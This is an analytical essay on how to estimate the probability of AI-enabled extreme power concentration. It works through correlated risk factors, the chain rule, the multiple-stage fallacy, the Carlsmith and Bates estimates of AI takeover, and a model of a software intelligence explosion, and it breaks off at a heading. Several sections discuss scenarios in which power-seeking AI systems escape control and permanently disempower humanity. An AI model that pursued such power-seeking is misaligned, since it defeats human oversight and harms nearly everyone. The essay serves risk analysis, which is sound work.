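# Correlated risk factors in estimates of AI-enabled power concentration

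## What is being estimated, and the five risk factors

Extreme power concentration is a state in which one actor or a small group, helped by AI, disempowers most people in a way that is entrenched and hard to reverse. People estimating its likelihood tend to break the question into parts, such as whether AI progress will speed up sharply, whether one company or country will pull far ahead, and whether a few people will keep the best systems to themselves. The combined estimate depends heavily on how correlated these parts are.

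Two of the five risk factors are a sudden burst of AI progress and one developer gaining a lead that nobody can check. If each has a 30% chance (a number invented for illustration), the chance of both depends on how they are related. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, thirty contain the burst and thirty contain the lead. If the two are unrelated, the lead occurs in 30% of the burst futures, so nine futures contain both, and the chance is 9%. If the lead occurs exactly when the burst does, the same thirty futures contain both, and the chance is 30%. If each rules out the other, the chance is 0%. With five factors at 30% each (also invented), the chance of all five is about 0.24% if they are independent and 30% if they always occur together, a more than hundredfold difference.

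### The outcome

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and treat power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Their definition of extreme power concentration has three components, all of which must hold.

AI must first enable someone to acquire power. This can happen through better models, control of hardware, or combining AI with some other advantage, such as a government's existing large security apparatus. Control of hardware is a plausible route because so few firms supply it. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, by value, at 83% in the first quarter of 2026. The actor must then use that power to disempower a majority of people politically, economically, by force or by controlling what they can know. Finally, the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched. Rulers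 have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, they lose that leverage, and a ruler no longer needs even the inner circle that might have staged a leadership challenge.

A coup in one country falls short of this. It might satisfy the first component, but a coup in the United States would directly disempower only a few hundred million of the world's eight billion people, and it might not last. Rose Hadshar argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so someone who captures one may still be far from the extreme outcome. Capturing a government can also take few people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. A coup could still be a large step towards the extreme outcome, particularly in a country that leads in AI, but anyone who starts from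 the probability of a coup also needs to estimate how likely it is to lead to that outcome.

### The five factors

A **fast takeoff** is several years of AI progress, at recent rates, happening in about a year or less. To tell whether one has occurred, an estimator needs to fix a measure of progress and a baseline period beforehand. If the baseline is 2023 to 2026, for example, a fast takeoff has occurred when a later twelve-month period brings as large a gain as those three years did. If the baseline moves, the threshold rises as progress speeds up, and a steady acceleration might never count.

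**Software intelligence explosion.** AI improves AI software, and the improved AI does so faster, until progress becomes rapid without more or better chips. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought describes a move from perhaps a thousand top human researchers to millions of automated ones. To count as a software intelligence explosion, progress would have to speed up sharply while the stock of chips stayed roughly constant; heavy use of AI in research would not be enough.

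A **decisive lead** is a capability gap so large and lasting that rivals and institutions can no longer check the leader. Being first is not enough, and the gap in months is not a reliable measure, because six months may matter far more when progress is very fast than when it is slow. A better test is what others can still do, such as whether a court can enforce its rulings against the leader or another state can deter it. Stead and Hobbs allow for a lead that builds gradually, opens rapidly in an intelligence explosion, or appears instantly because somebody hacks or seizes the systems.

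**Exclusive access** means that only a few people can use the strongest AI systems, and they often keep the systems' abilities secret. Companies already run some models internally without releasing them, as 80,000 Hours notes, which is a loose version of this factor. The factor should count as occurring only when legislatures, courts, auditors and competitors all lack comparable systems for long enough to matter. It can occur even when developers mean well, for example if they restrict a dangerous model to prevent misuse.

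**Automated enforcement.** AI systems do the policing, surveillance or fighting in place of people who could refuse orders. Davidson sets the threshold at full replacement, since a leader still depends on soldiers and officials while AI only assists them. That threshold is much higher than the first deployment of a fully autonomous weapon. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that at least one G20 country would deploy such a weapon by 2030.

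These five factors overlap. For example, a software intelligence explosion is one way to get a fast takeoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the explosion has a 25% chance and a fast takeoff from any cause has a 35% chance. The other 10 percentage points come from routes such as a surge in chip supply. If every software intelligence explosion produces a fast takeoff, the chance of both is 25%. Multiplying the two gives under 9%, because it counts the improbability of the explosion twice. The true figure may be somewhat below 25%, since an explosion could fizzle before it delivered several years' worth of progress, but that correction is small compared with the error from multiplying.

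Decisive lead and exclusive access also overlap, though less completely, because a leader that gives its best systems to its rivals loses much of its lead.

Extreme power concentration is also a different event from all five factors occurring together, since either can happen without the other. 80,000 Hours sketches a fictional future in which a company called Apex AI sets off an intelligence explosion in 2029, with competitors only months behind. The US government folds the industry into a classified council, only insiders get the best tools, and by 2035 the executives steer every major decision through the AI advisers that everyone relies on. They could take control outright but don't need to. Apex reaches this position without a robot army or a long initial lead over other developers. Conversely, a government might hold all five advantages and stay within the law. An estimate of the outcome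 therefore needs both the probability that all five factors occur and the probability of the outcome given all five, four, or none of them.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

A marginal probability is the probability of one factor taken alone, averaged over everything else. A conditional probability is the probability of a factor given that others have occurred. A joint probability is the probability that several factors all occur. The chain rule connects them:

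P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Of the hundred futures described earlier, thirty have a fast takeoff and thirty have a decisive lead. If a fast takeoff makes a lead more likely, so that 60% of the takeoff futures contain one, then eighteen futures have both. The joint probability is 18%, twice the 9% expected if the two were independent. The other twelve leads must fall among the seventy futures without a takeoff, so the conditional probability there is about 17%. The marginal 30% is the weighted average of 60% and 17%. Calculating the implied figure is a useful check on estimates, because someone who gives a lead a 30% chance overall and 60% after a takeoff is committed to about 17% without one, and may not believe that.

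For the five factors the rule just gets longer. Write S for the software intelligence explosion, T for fast takeoff, L for decisive lead, X for exclusive access and E for automated enforcement:

P(all five) = P(S) × P(T given S) × P(L given S, T) × P(X given S, T, L) × P(E given S, T, L, X)

This is exact and does not assume that the factors are independent. They can be taken in any order, and the answer will be the same if the inputs are consistent. On the view above, P(T given S) is close to 1, which removes the double counting without any special adjustment. Errors arise when someone uses marginal probabilities for the later terms, such as the overall probability of automated enforcement instead of its probability in a world where one group already has a decisive lead and sole use of the best AI.

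Multiplying the marginal probabilities of two factors underestimates the chance of both when one makes the other more likely (positive dependence), and overestimates it when one makes the other less likely (negative dependence). Two factors can be positively dependent without either causing the other if they share a cause. In Davidson's account, for example, automated AI research would speed up persuasion, cyber-offence and military robotics all at once. Dependence can also be negative. 80,000 Hours points out that people who doubt whether AI systems will reliably pursue their users' goals may deploy less AI, and that would-be usurpers may fear the AI will turn on them. On that reasoning, very fast progress that outran safety testing could make some leaders slower to hand their police and army to machines.

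### Published estimates

80,000 Hours gives no joint estimate. Its profile calls some of the underlying mechanisms "decently likely", naming the replacement of human workers and the feedback loops that could give one developer a big lead. This is partly based on a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. That probability is conditional on reaching human-level machine intelligence, so it should not be used as the marginal chance of explosive progress.

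Hadshar's profile then describes three dynamics: power grabs over institutions, economic forces that make some actors rich enough to bypass institutions, and interference with people's ability to understand events and coordinate. She argues that these could be "mutually reinforcing". Control of a government or leading company makes it easier to amass wealth and steer information, wealth buys political influence, and a confused public doesn't resist either. If she is right, the dynamics are positively correlated, and multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of all three happening together. The size of the understatement is unknown. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree even about which of the three matters most, and the profile lists ways that power could stay spread out, including weak feedback loops in AI research and an electorate that defends its position.

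Experts have estimated the probability of related events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise. The 272 panel members rated the risks in their own areas of expertise. For power centralization, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18.0% on average if current practices continue (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8), and at 11% if governments and companies take pragmatic measures. These estimates cover a much broader event than extreme power concentration. The category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a harm counts as catastrophic if it causes a million deaths, an intangible harm on the scale of authoritarian lock-in, or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so a costly monopoly could qualify. Saeri and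 colleagues did not assess the joint probability of catastrophes across their 24 risks, and they warn that the outcomes are likely correlated.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked about an even milder outcome. For its *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 350 experts used sliders from zero to 100 to predict how concentrated AI capabilities would be in 2035. Almost 70% said frontier labs would be the most powerful nonstate actors by then. That figure is the share of respondents who hold a view, so it cannot be used as a probability in the chain rule.

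Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, gave a personal guess in the interview, first released as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). He put the risk of such a coup in the United States over thirty years at around 10%, compared with perhaps 2% from existing political trends without AI. The guess is not based on a calculation and covers only one country. His answer about the next five years is more useful for a joint estimate, though he declined to name a figure. He said he would see no risk in that period if not for the chance that automated AI research causes an intelligence explosion. His five-year probability conditional on no explosion is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the risk comes from scenarios with one.

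The economist Bryan Caplan, at Econlib (2008), put 5% on a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting a thousand or more. This is a judgement about totalitarianism in general, AI or no AI. Caplan's conditional probabilities, which 80,000 Hours quotes elsewhere, show how much a single average can cover: 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, an overall 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. (Caplan leaves room for cases in between, so the true implication is looser.)

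Only one of these estimates is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. 80,000 Hours' profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) estimates the risk, over roughly the next century, of a regime entrenching itself indefinitely. Clare gives 25% to technology making entrenchment possible, 25% to a leader or group trying it, and 5% to their gaining a decisive advantage and succeeding, for a product of about 0.3%. Clare describes the 5% as the chance of success assuming that entrenchment is possible and someone tries, as multiplying the stages requires. The result is still sensitive to its inputs. Doubling all three, which would not be unreasonable given the uncertainty Clare acknowledges, raises it eightfold to 2.5%.

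An earlier version of the profile estimated the risk at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower. David Althaus objected that the risk of a totalitarian regime controlling a sizeable part of the future, as opposed to all of it, was considerably higher, perhaps above 1%. The gap comes partly from estimating different outcomes and partly from a link between stages. Clare expects other countries to resist a rising totalitarian power, which is partly why the estimated chance of success is low. Althaus replies that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. If a member of such a bloc makes the bid for permanent power, it may meet less resistance than expected, so the chance of success depends on who makes the attempt. Treating the three stages as unrelated would miss this and come close to what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

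## Why multiplying stage probabilities goes wrong

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who described it in a 2016 Facebook post. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Yudkowsky objects that this method can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen.

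He blames three errors. First, people multiply unconditional probabilities, when they should judge each stage on the assumption that all earlier ones have happened. Knowing this doesn't fully solve the problem, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds much less than living through one. Second, people avoid high probabilities. Eight stages at 75% each multiply to 10%, so anyone who thinks it overconfident to go above 75% will get a low figure for any eight-stage event, and a motivated sceptic can lower it further by adding stages. Third, people treat optional stages as required and leave out other ways of reaching the outcome.

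A chain sometimes needs very high stage probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. In that example, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires each probability feeding into it to be about 99.3%. An assessor who thought it unreasonable to claim more than 90% for any probability would have to reject every such argument, regardless of its quality.

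### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, comparing him to flimsy earlier candidates such as Herman Cain (Morris 2016). Silver listed six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, and multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

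By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver had given each of the two remaining stages a 50% chance, which implied 25% overall. Getting close to 74% would take probabilities of about 90% and 80% for those stages, which would have sounded reckless the previous August.

The market price is better evidence against the 2% forecast than Trump's victory is, because it bears on the conditional probabilities. It suggests that 50% was much too low for the last two stages once Trump had survived the first four. His victory alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since things with a 2% chance do happen.

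A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 40%. His overall chance of passing any single stage is then 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), the figure Silver used. But each stage he passes is evidence that he is strong, so his conditional chances climb from 50% at the first stage to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. His chance of passing all six is 11%, and after four passes he has a 72% chance of passing the other two. Many other invented numbers would also land near the market price, so the match proves nothing about Trump. The model does show that multiplying the marginal probabilities can understate the joint probability by a factor of seven, even when every marginal is right, because it ignores a common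 cause, here the candidate's strength.

The stage method may not have been the only cause of the forecast's error. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver's post-mortem that the forecast had no real statistical model behind it. Silver said he had "acted like a pundit", while the data had long pointed towards Trump. He also suggested in the post-mortem that 10–12% would have been a better starting probability.

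### The replies

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016) answered point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*.

He said his estimates were conditional, though he had explained this only in a footnote. For example, his figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He left out alternative routes because he could find none that mattered. Someone might revive the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer, but the preserving chemicals are so toxic that he gave this less than a 0.1% chance. He partly conceded the point about middling probabilities. His first version had so many "other" categories that together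 they gave a 75% chance of failure for unlisted reasons, and he fixed this in a later version. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had chosen beforehand the probability at which he would sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic.

Kaufman agreed that conditioning is hard, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason. For example, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would also reduce most of the later obstacles to revival. Kaufman's estimate used about thirty probabilities, and it is doubtful that anyone could adjust all of them for every such explanation.

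Still, Kaufman thinks the method is generally good, because it makes people think through the steps and helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of being too optimistic about one's own plans. His best example is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people will get through each step towards a purchase. He says these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so its rates are automatically conditional. AI forecasters can't do this, because they have no sample of worlds that reached a decisive lead.

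The chain rule is exact, so a staged estimate can be wrong only if a probability is wrong or if the stages don't cover every way of reaching the outcome. A critic who says "multiple-stage fallacy" still has to identify the bad probability or the missing route. Two examples don't establish that the method usually fails, and Kaufman asked for more cases. In the discussion under his Facebook post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, remembered its top forecasters using staged estimates all the time.

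When staged estimates are too low, the main reason is probably that forecasters didn't raise the conditional probabilities enough to account for the earlier stages having happened. Routes the estimate leaves out may often matter less, since many outcomes could hardly happen without most of the listed stages. A single hunch often shapes several of the probabilities. Someone who expects smooth AI progress will give low probabilities to a fast takeoff, a decisive lead, and institutions being overwhelmed. If a fast takeoff happens anyway, the hunch was wrong and the other two probabilities should rise, but people tend to correct only their takeoff prediction and go on expecting smooth progress.

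Other people's forecasts are also evidence. Estimators often break an outcome into stages because someone else thinks it is likely. If the first three stages happen as that person expected, estimators have reason to trust the same person about the fourth, even without understanding the reasoning.

### The reverse error

Judging the whole outcome at once can also go wrong. In an experiment from the early 1970s, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from bags, with each marble put back after the draw. Most preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on a single red from a bag that was half red, although the seven-draw bet had a slightly lower chance of winning (48% against 50%). Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet had a slightly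 higher chance (52%). So people overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. These bets had known odds, so they give little idea of how large any such bias would be in forecasts about AI, but the bias runs in the opposite direction from the one Yudkowsky describes.

Lists can push estimates up as well as down. Suppose someone names ten routes to extreme power concentration and gives each a 10% chance (invented numbers). Adding them gives 100%, which is right only if no two routes can occur together. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough and always occur together, the chance is 10%. Errors in the individual figures matter too. If each route should have been given 2%, the chance assuming independence would fall from 65% to 18%. People rarely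 write this calculation down. Instead, they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a high number.

Positive dependence, which raises the chance that several things all occur, therefore lowers the chance that at least one of them does.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the contrast with two writers on AI takeover. Joseph Carlsmith's model requires six conditions to all hold. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several conditions, any one of which could cause catastrophe. Soares has also given his own probabilities for Carlsmith's six conditions, which makes their disagreement easier to examine.

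*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems pursuing unintended objectives would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Its premises concern highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares 2021) gives alternative figures.

| Premise, given all those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
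|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 95% |
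| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith avoids the most basic error because his stages are explicitly conditional. A shorter version in his appendix shows the effect of conditioning. It drops the premise about incentives, and his probability that safe systems are much harder to build falls from 40% to 35%, because an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives. Together, these figures imply a probability of 15% in worlds without strong incentives (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%), which readers can judge for plausibility.

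He also warned that people may fail to update on earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are, and that adding premises tends to lower the answer. But using very few premises, he added, can hide how much an argument requires. His own answer ranged from about 1% with low figures throughout to about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the stages. Changing one stage would be enough, since raising the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would double the product.

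Soares doubts that Carlsmith's 5% reflects much beyond the format of multiplying stages. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, the product tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two. Soares thinks conditional probabilities should become extreme late in a chain, because if two surprising stages have already happened, there is probably some force that will bring about the rest. He suspects he makes the same error, because his own quick estimates came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

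Carlsmith tried to guard against framing effects by also estimating the chance that things go well. Soares replies that in this version survival needs only one of several things to go right, so moderate probabilities make it look likely. He prefers to list what survival requires. In an illustration that doesn't reflect his own views, survival requires at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%, so moderate probabilities now make catastrophe look likely.

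In comments on the critique, Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive even if not all three hold, so their product is not the chance of survival. He says some arguments do need many things to be true, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. The skill lies in splitting an argument where it naturally divides, and anything that drives several premises should become a premise itself. In Silver's case, that would mean estimating how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner, while allowing that he could win without being one. Carlsmith does make one concession, which is that he was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage may be worlds where humanity loses control altogether.

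The number of stages can explain only a small part of this disagreement. On the three-premise version, Carlsmith still gets about 5% and Soares gets 77%, though Carlsmith's result is not an independent check because he tried to keep his versions consistent. Switching versions changes Soares's estimate by eight points, while the two men's estimates differ by more than sixty points on either version. They mostly disagree about AI, particularly about how hard it is to make safe and whether society would respond to an early disaster.

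### Bates's simulation

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a headline figure of 1.6% for the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that advanced AI is invented. The essay adapts Carlsmith's structure and uses a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Respondents estimated the probability of each stage assuming the previous stages had occurred. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, not far from their average direct estimate of 23.2% for the whole outcome.

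The much lower headline estimate comes from 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each stage separately, then multiplied the answers. Although the questions were worded conditionally, the draws were independent, so the simulations could combine answers from different people into a forecast that no respondent held. In an invented example with two respondents and two stages, an optimist gives 10% to both stages and a pessimist gives 90% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers adds two combinations that each give 9%, which lowers the average to 25%.

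How much this mattered depends on how strongly the real answers were correlated. Low answers clustered somewhat. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and five of those gave more than one. Bates thought this too weak to overturn the conclusion, but acknowledged in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Multiplying each respondent's own answers before averaging would have avoided the problem.

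The choice of average also mattered. The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which a few very low results can pull down sharply, and the ordinary average of the same simulations is just under 10%. If someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or 50%, their overall probability is 26%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used, would give 12.5%.

Bates puts more weight on the spread of results than on any average, and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This treats disagreement between people as if it were variation between possible worlds. One person may think takeover depends on something like a coin toss, while another thinks it is either almost certain or almost impossible, with equal odds on each. Both will write 50% on the survey, so their answers enter the simulation as the same number.

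### From AI takeover to people seizing power

Both estimates concern takeover by AI, so neither can be used as the probability of extreme power concentration. Carlsmith leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers human actors in the wrong ways. Bates includes a stage at which nobody has deliberately given AI a catastrophic task, and respondents gave this an average probability of 62.5%. Anyone who thought such misuse very likely would have given this stage a low probability, which lowers the final product, so a small product can reflect an expectation that a different disaster would happen first.

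Some factors may also raise the risk of one kind of takeover while lowering the risk of another. Takeover by AI requires AI that escapes human control, whereas people who seize power with AI mostly need it to obey them. Evidence that AI is hard to control would therefore raise most estimates of the risk of AI takeover and might lower estimates of the risk that people use AI to seize power.

The same arithmetic applies to power concentration, and it is again difficult to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. The search for common causes also carries over. Carlsmith considered a fast and concentrated takeoff as one possible link between his premises. For power concentration, fast takeoff is already one of the five factors, so an estimator can condition on it explicitly instead of letting it influence the other answers unnoticed.

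Optional stages are a bigger problem here than they were for Carlsmith. He would add only a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit his premises. The five factors are much further from being requirements, as the Apex AI scenario illustrates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in every case would obscure differences between mechanisms. It splits the total according to whether a specified catastrophe occurs, and the same can be done with the five factors:

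P(extreme concentration) = P(extreme concentration with all five factors) + P(extreme concentration without all five)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all five factors occur together with probability 4% and lead to extreme concentration half the time, while the other 96% of futures lead to it 3% of the time. The five-factor chain then contributes 2 percentage points of risk and the other futures about 2.9, so even a perfect estimate of the chain would miss more than half the risk.

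### A checklist for staged estimates

- Ask of each stage whether the outcome could happen without it. If so, estimate those routes too.
- Write the earlier stages into every question, as in "given a fast takeoff and a decisive lead, how likely is exclusive access?" Ways of asking such questions come later.
- Before estimating a late stage, name the likeliest reason the earlier ones happened, and let that reason change the number.
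- Look for one fact that would move several stages. Make it a stage of its own, and keep the cases where it is false.
- Repeat the estimate with fewer stages and as a single direct guess, then trace any gap to a particular number.
- List what would have to go right, as well as what would have to go wrong.
- Before adding up alternative routes, check how often they would occur together.
- With several forecasters, multiply each person's answers before averaging across people.

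## How automated AI research could speed up progress

The most discussed possible cause of a fast takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. If this loop ran fast enough, it could be a common cause of the other risk factors, because the same burst of progress might widen a leader's advantage, give the leader reasons for secrecy, and produce machines that can replace soldiers and police. The probability of each depends on how fast progress gets, so a joint estimate needs a distribution of speeds as well as the probability that the loop starts.

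In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do the work of any remote researcher at a leading AI company and the stock of chips then stayed the same. They hold chips fixed because sceptics usually doubt that AI could design and manufacture better ones quickly. Software, which includes training methods, data, network designs and the tools around a model, can improve without new factories and already improves quickly. They estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every six months.

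Each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who can then find further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson compared the past rate of software improvement with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that the feedback probably outweighs the diminishing returns.

### The model

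In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate AI progress from the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. They assume that the company gets no more chips and that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risk.

Write A for the level of software, W for research labour and C for the computing power available for experiments. Leaving out constants that only set the units, the law of motion is:

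dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β), where R = W^α × C^(1−α)

R is the total research effort, and the median values for the three exponents are as follows.

- α = 0.5 is the weight of labour relative to experiments.
- λ = 0.6 allows for duplicated work. Doubling the effort at any moment raises the pace by only about 52%.
- β = 0.25 reflects how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better.

Once AI does the research, W rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of W gives the growth rate:

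(dA/dt) / A = constant × A^(λα − β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λα is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Davidson and Houlden define r as λα divided by β, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Researchers can try to measure r because it is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If one doubling of effort brings more than one doubling of software, the enlarged AI workforce will finish the next doubling sooner.

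### A few doublings by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting as a doubling any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Their median guess is that full automation makes software progress 8 times as fast, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11.4 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p = λα = 0.3.

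If r is 2.4, the multiplier is 2^(−0.175), or about 0.89, and the second doubling takes 10.1 days. If r is 0.6, the multiplier is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the second doubling takes 13.1 days.

| r, kept constant | Days for doublings 1 to 5 | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 11.4, 10.1, 8.9, 7.9, 7.0 | about 3 months |
| 1.2 | 11.4, 11.0, 10.6, 10.3, 9.9 | about 6 months |
| 0.6 | 11.4, 13.1, 15.0, 17.2, 19.8 | about 5.6 years |

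Twenty-four doublings would take six years at the old rate of software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and extra computing power each supplied half of recent AI progress, so these doublings equal three years of AI progress overall. The cases look similar over the first few doublings, but by the twenty-fourth they differ by years.

In the full model, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at a limit, because software can't improve forever. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. With the median limit, which is 11 years' worth of progress away, the pace would rise for less than two years' worth of progress and then fall.

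### Where the parameter values come from

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median speed-up of 8 is lower than most of the estimates it is based on. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates that implied a speed-up of 10 for software, or 28 when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. The model's equation gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems may make many of the easy gains before full automation arrives.

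For r, they began with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised it to 2.8 because efficiency gains also allow more capable models, and then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because experiments would no longer get more computing power each year, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. Several of these adjustments are judgement calls, and the result is close to the threshold. For example, the first adjustment multiplies the estimate by 2, a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Changing only that factor to 1.7 would lower r to about 1.0.

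The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human's lifetime of learning. They also guess that human learning could itself become 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient. Together, these guesses put the limits 6 to 16 factors of ten away. The effective computing power behind AI (chips and software combined) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress.

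### The resulting speeds

In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. Within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, so they report the one-year results as about 60% and 20%.

All of these are conditional probabilities. They assume that full automation has arrived, that the company doesn't slow down, and that increases in effective computing power keep improving AI as they have recently. If someone gives full automation a 50% chance by some date (an invented number), this route adds about 29 percentage points to the chance of a fast takeoff, not 57.

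Because software supplies half of progress and the stock of chips is fixed, achieving three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, on average. Achieving ten years of progress requires it to improve 20 times as fast. Given the range Davidson and Houlden use, the initial speed-up alone has a 60% chance of exceeding a factor of six and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. These probabilities nearly match the simulation's results, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. A large initial speed-up can therefore be enough for a fast takeoff even if r is slightly below 1.

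The fastest cases probably matter most for power concentration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance that a decisive lead, exclusive access and automated enforcement all follow is 1% if full automation brings less than three years of progress in a year, 5% if it brings three to ten, and 30% if it brings more than ten. Weighting these chances by the simulation's probabilities for the three cases (43%, 39% and 18%) gives an overall chance of 7.8%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the fastest 18% of cases.

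Small changes to the model can affect this tail much more than the middle of the distribution. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden let AI speed up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of fitting in ten rises to 32%. They think this is probably because the variant starts earlier, when returns are higher and limits are further off. With the same invented probabilities, the total would rise from 7.8% to 11.4%. They also warn that their smooth trends leave out the possibility that the current approach stalls or that a radically better one emerges, so the model understates both tails.

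### Compute for experiments

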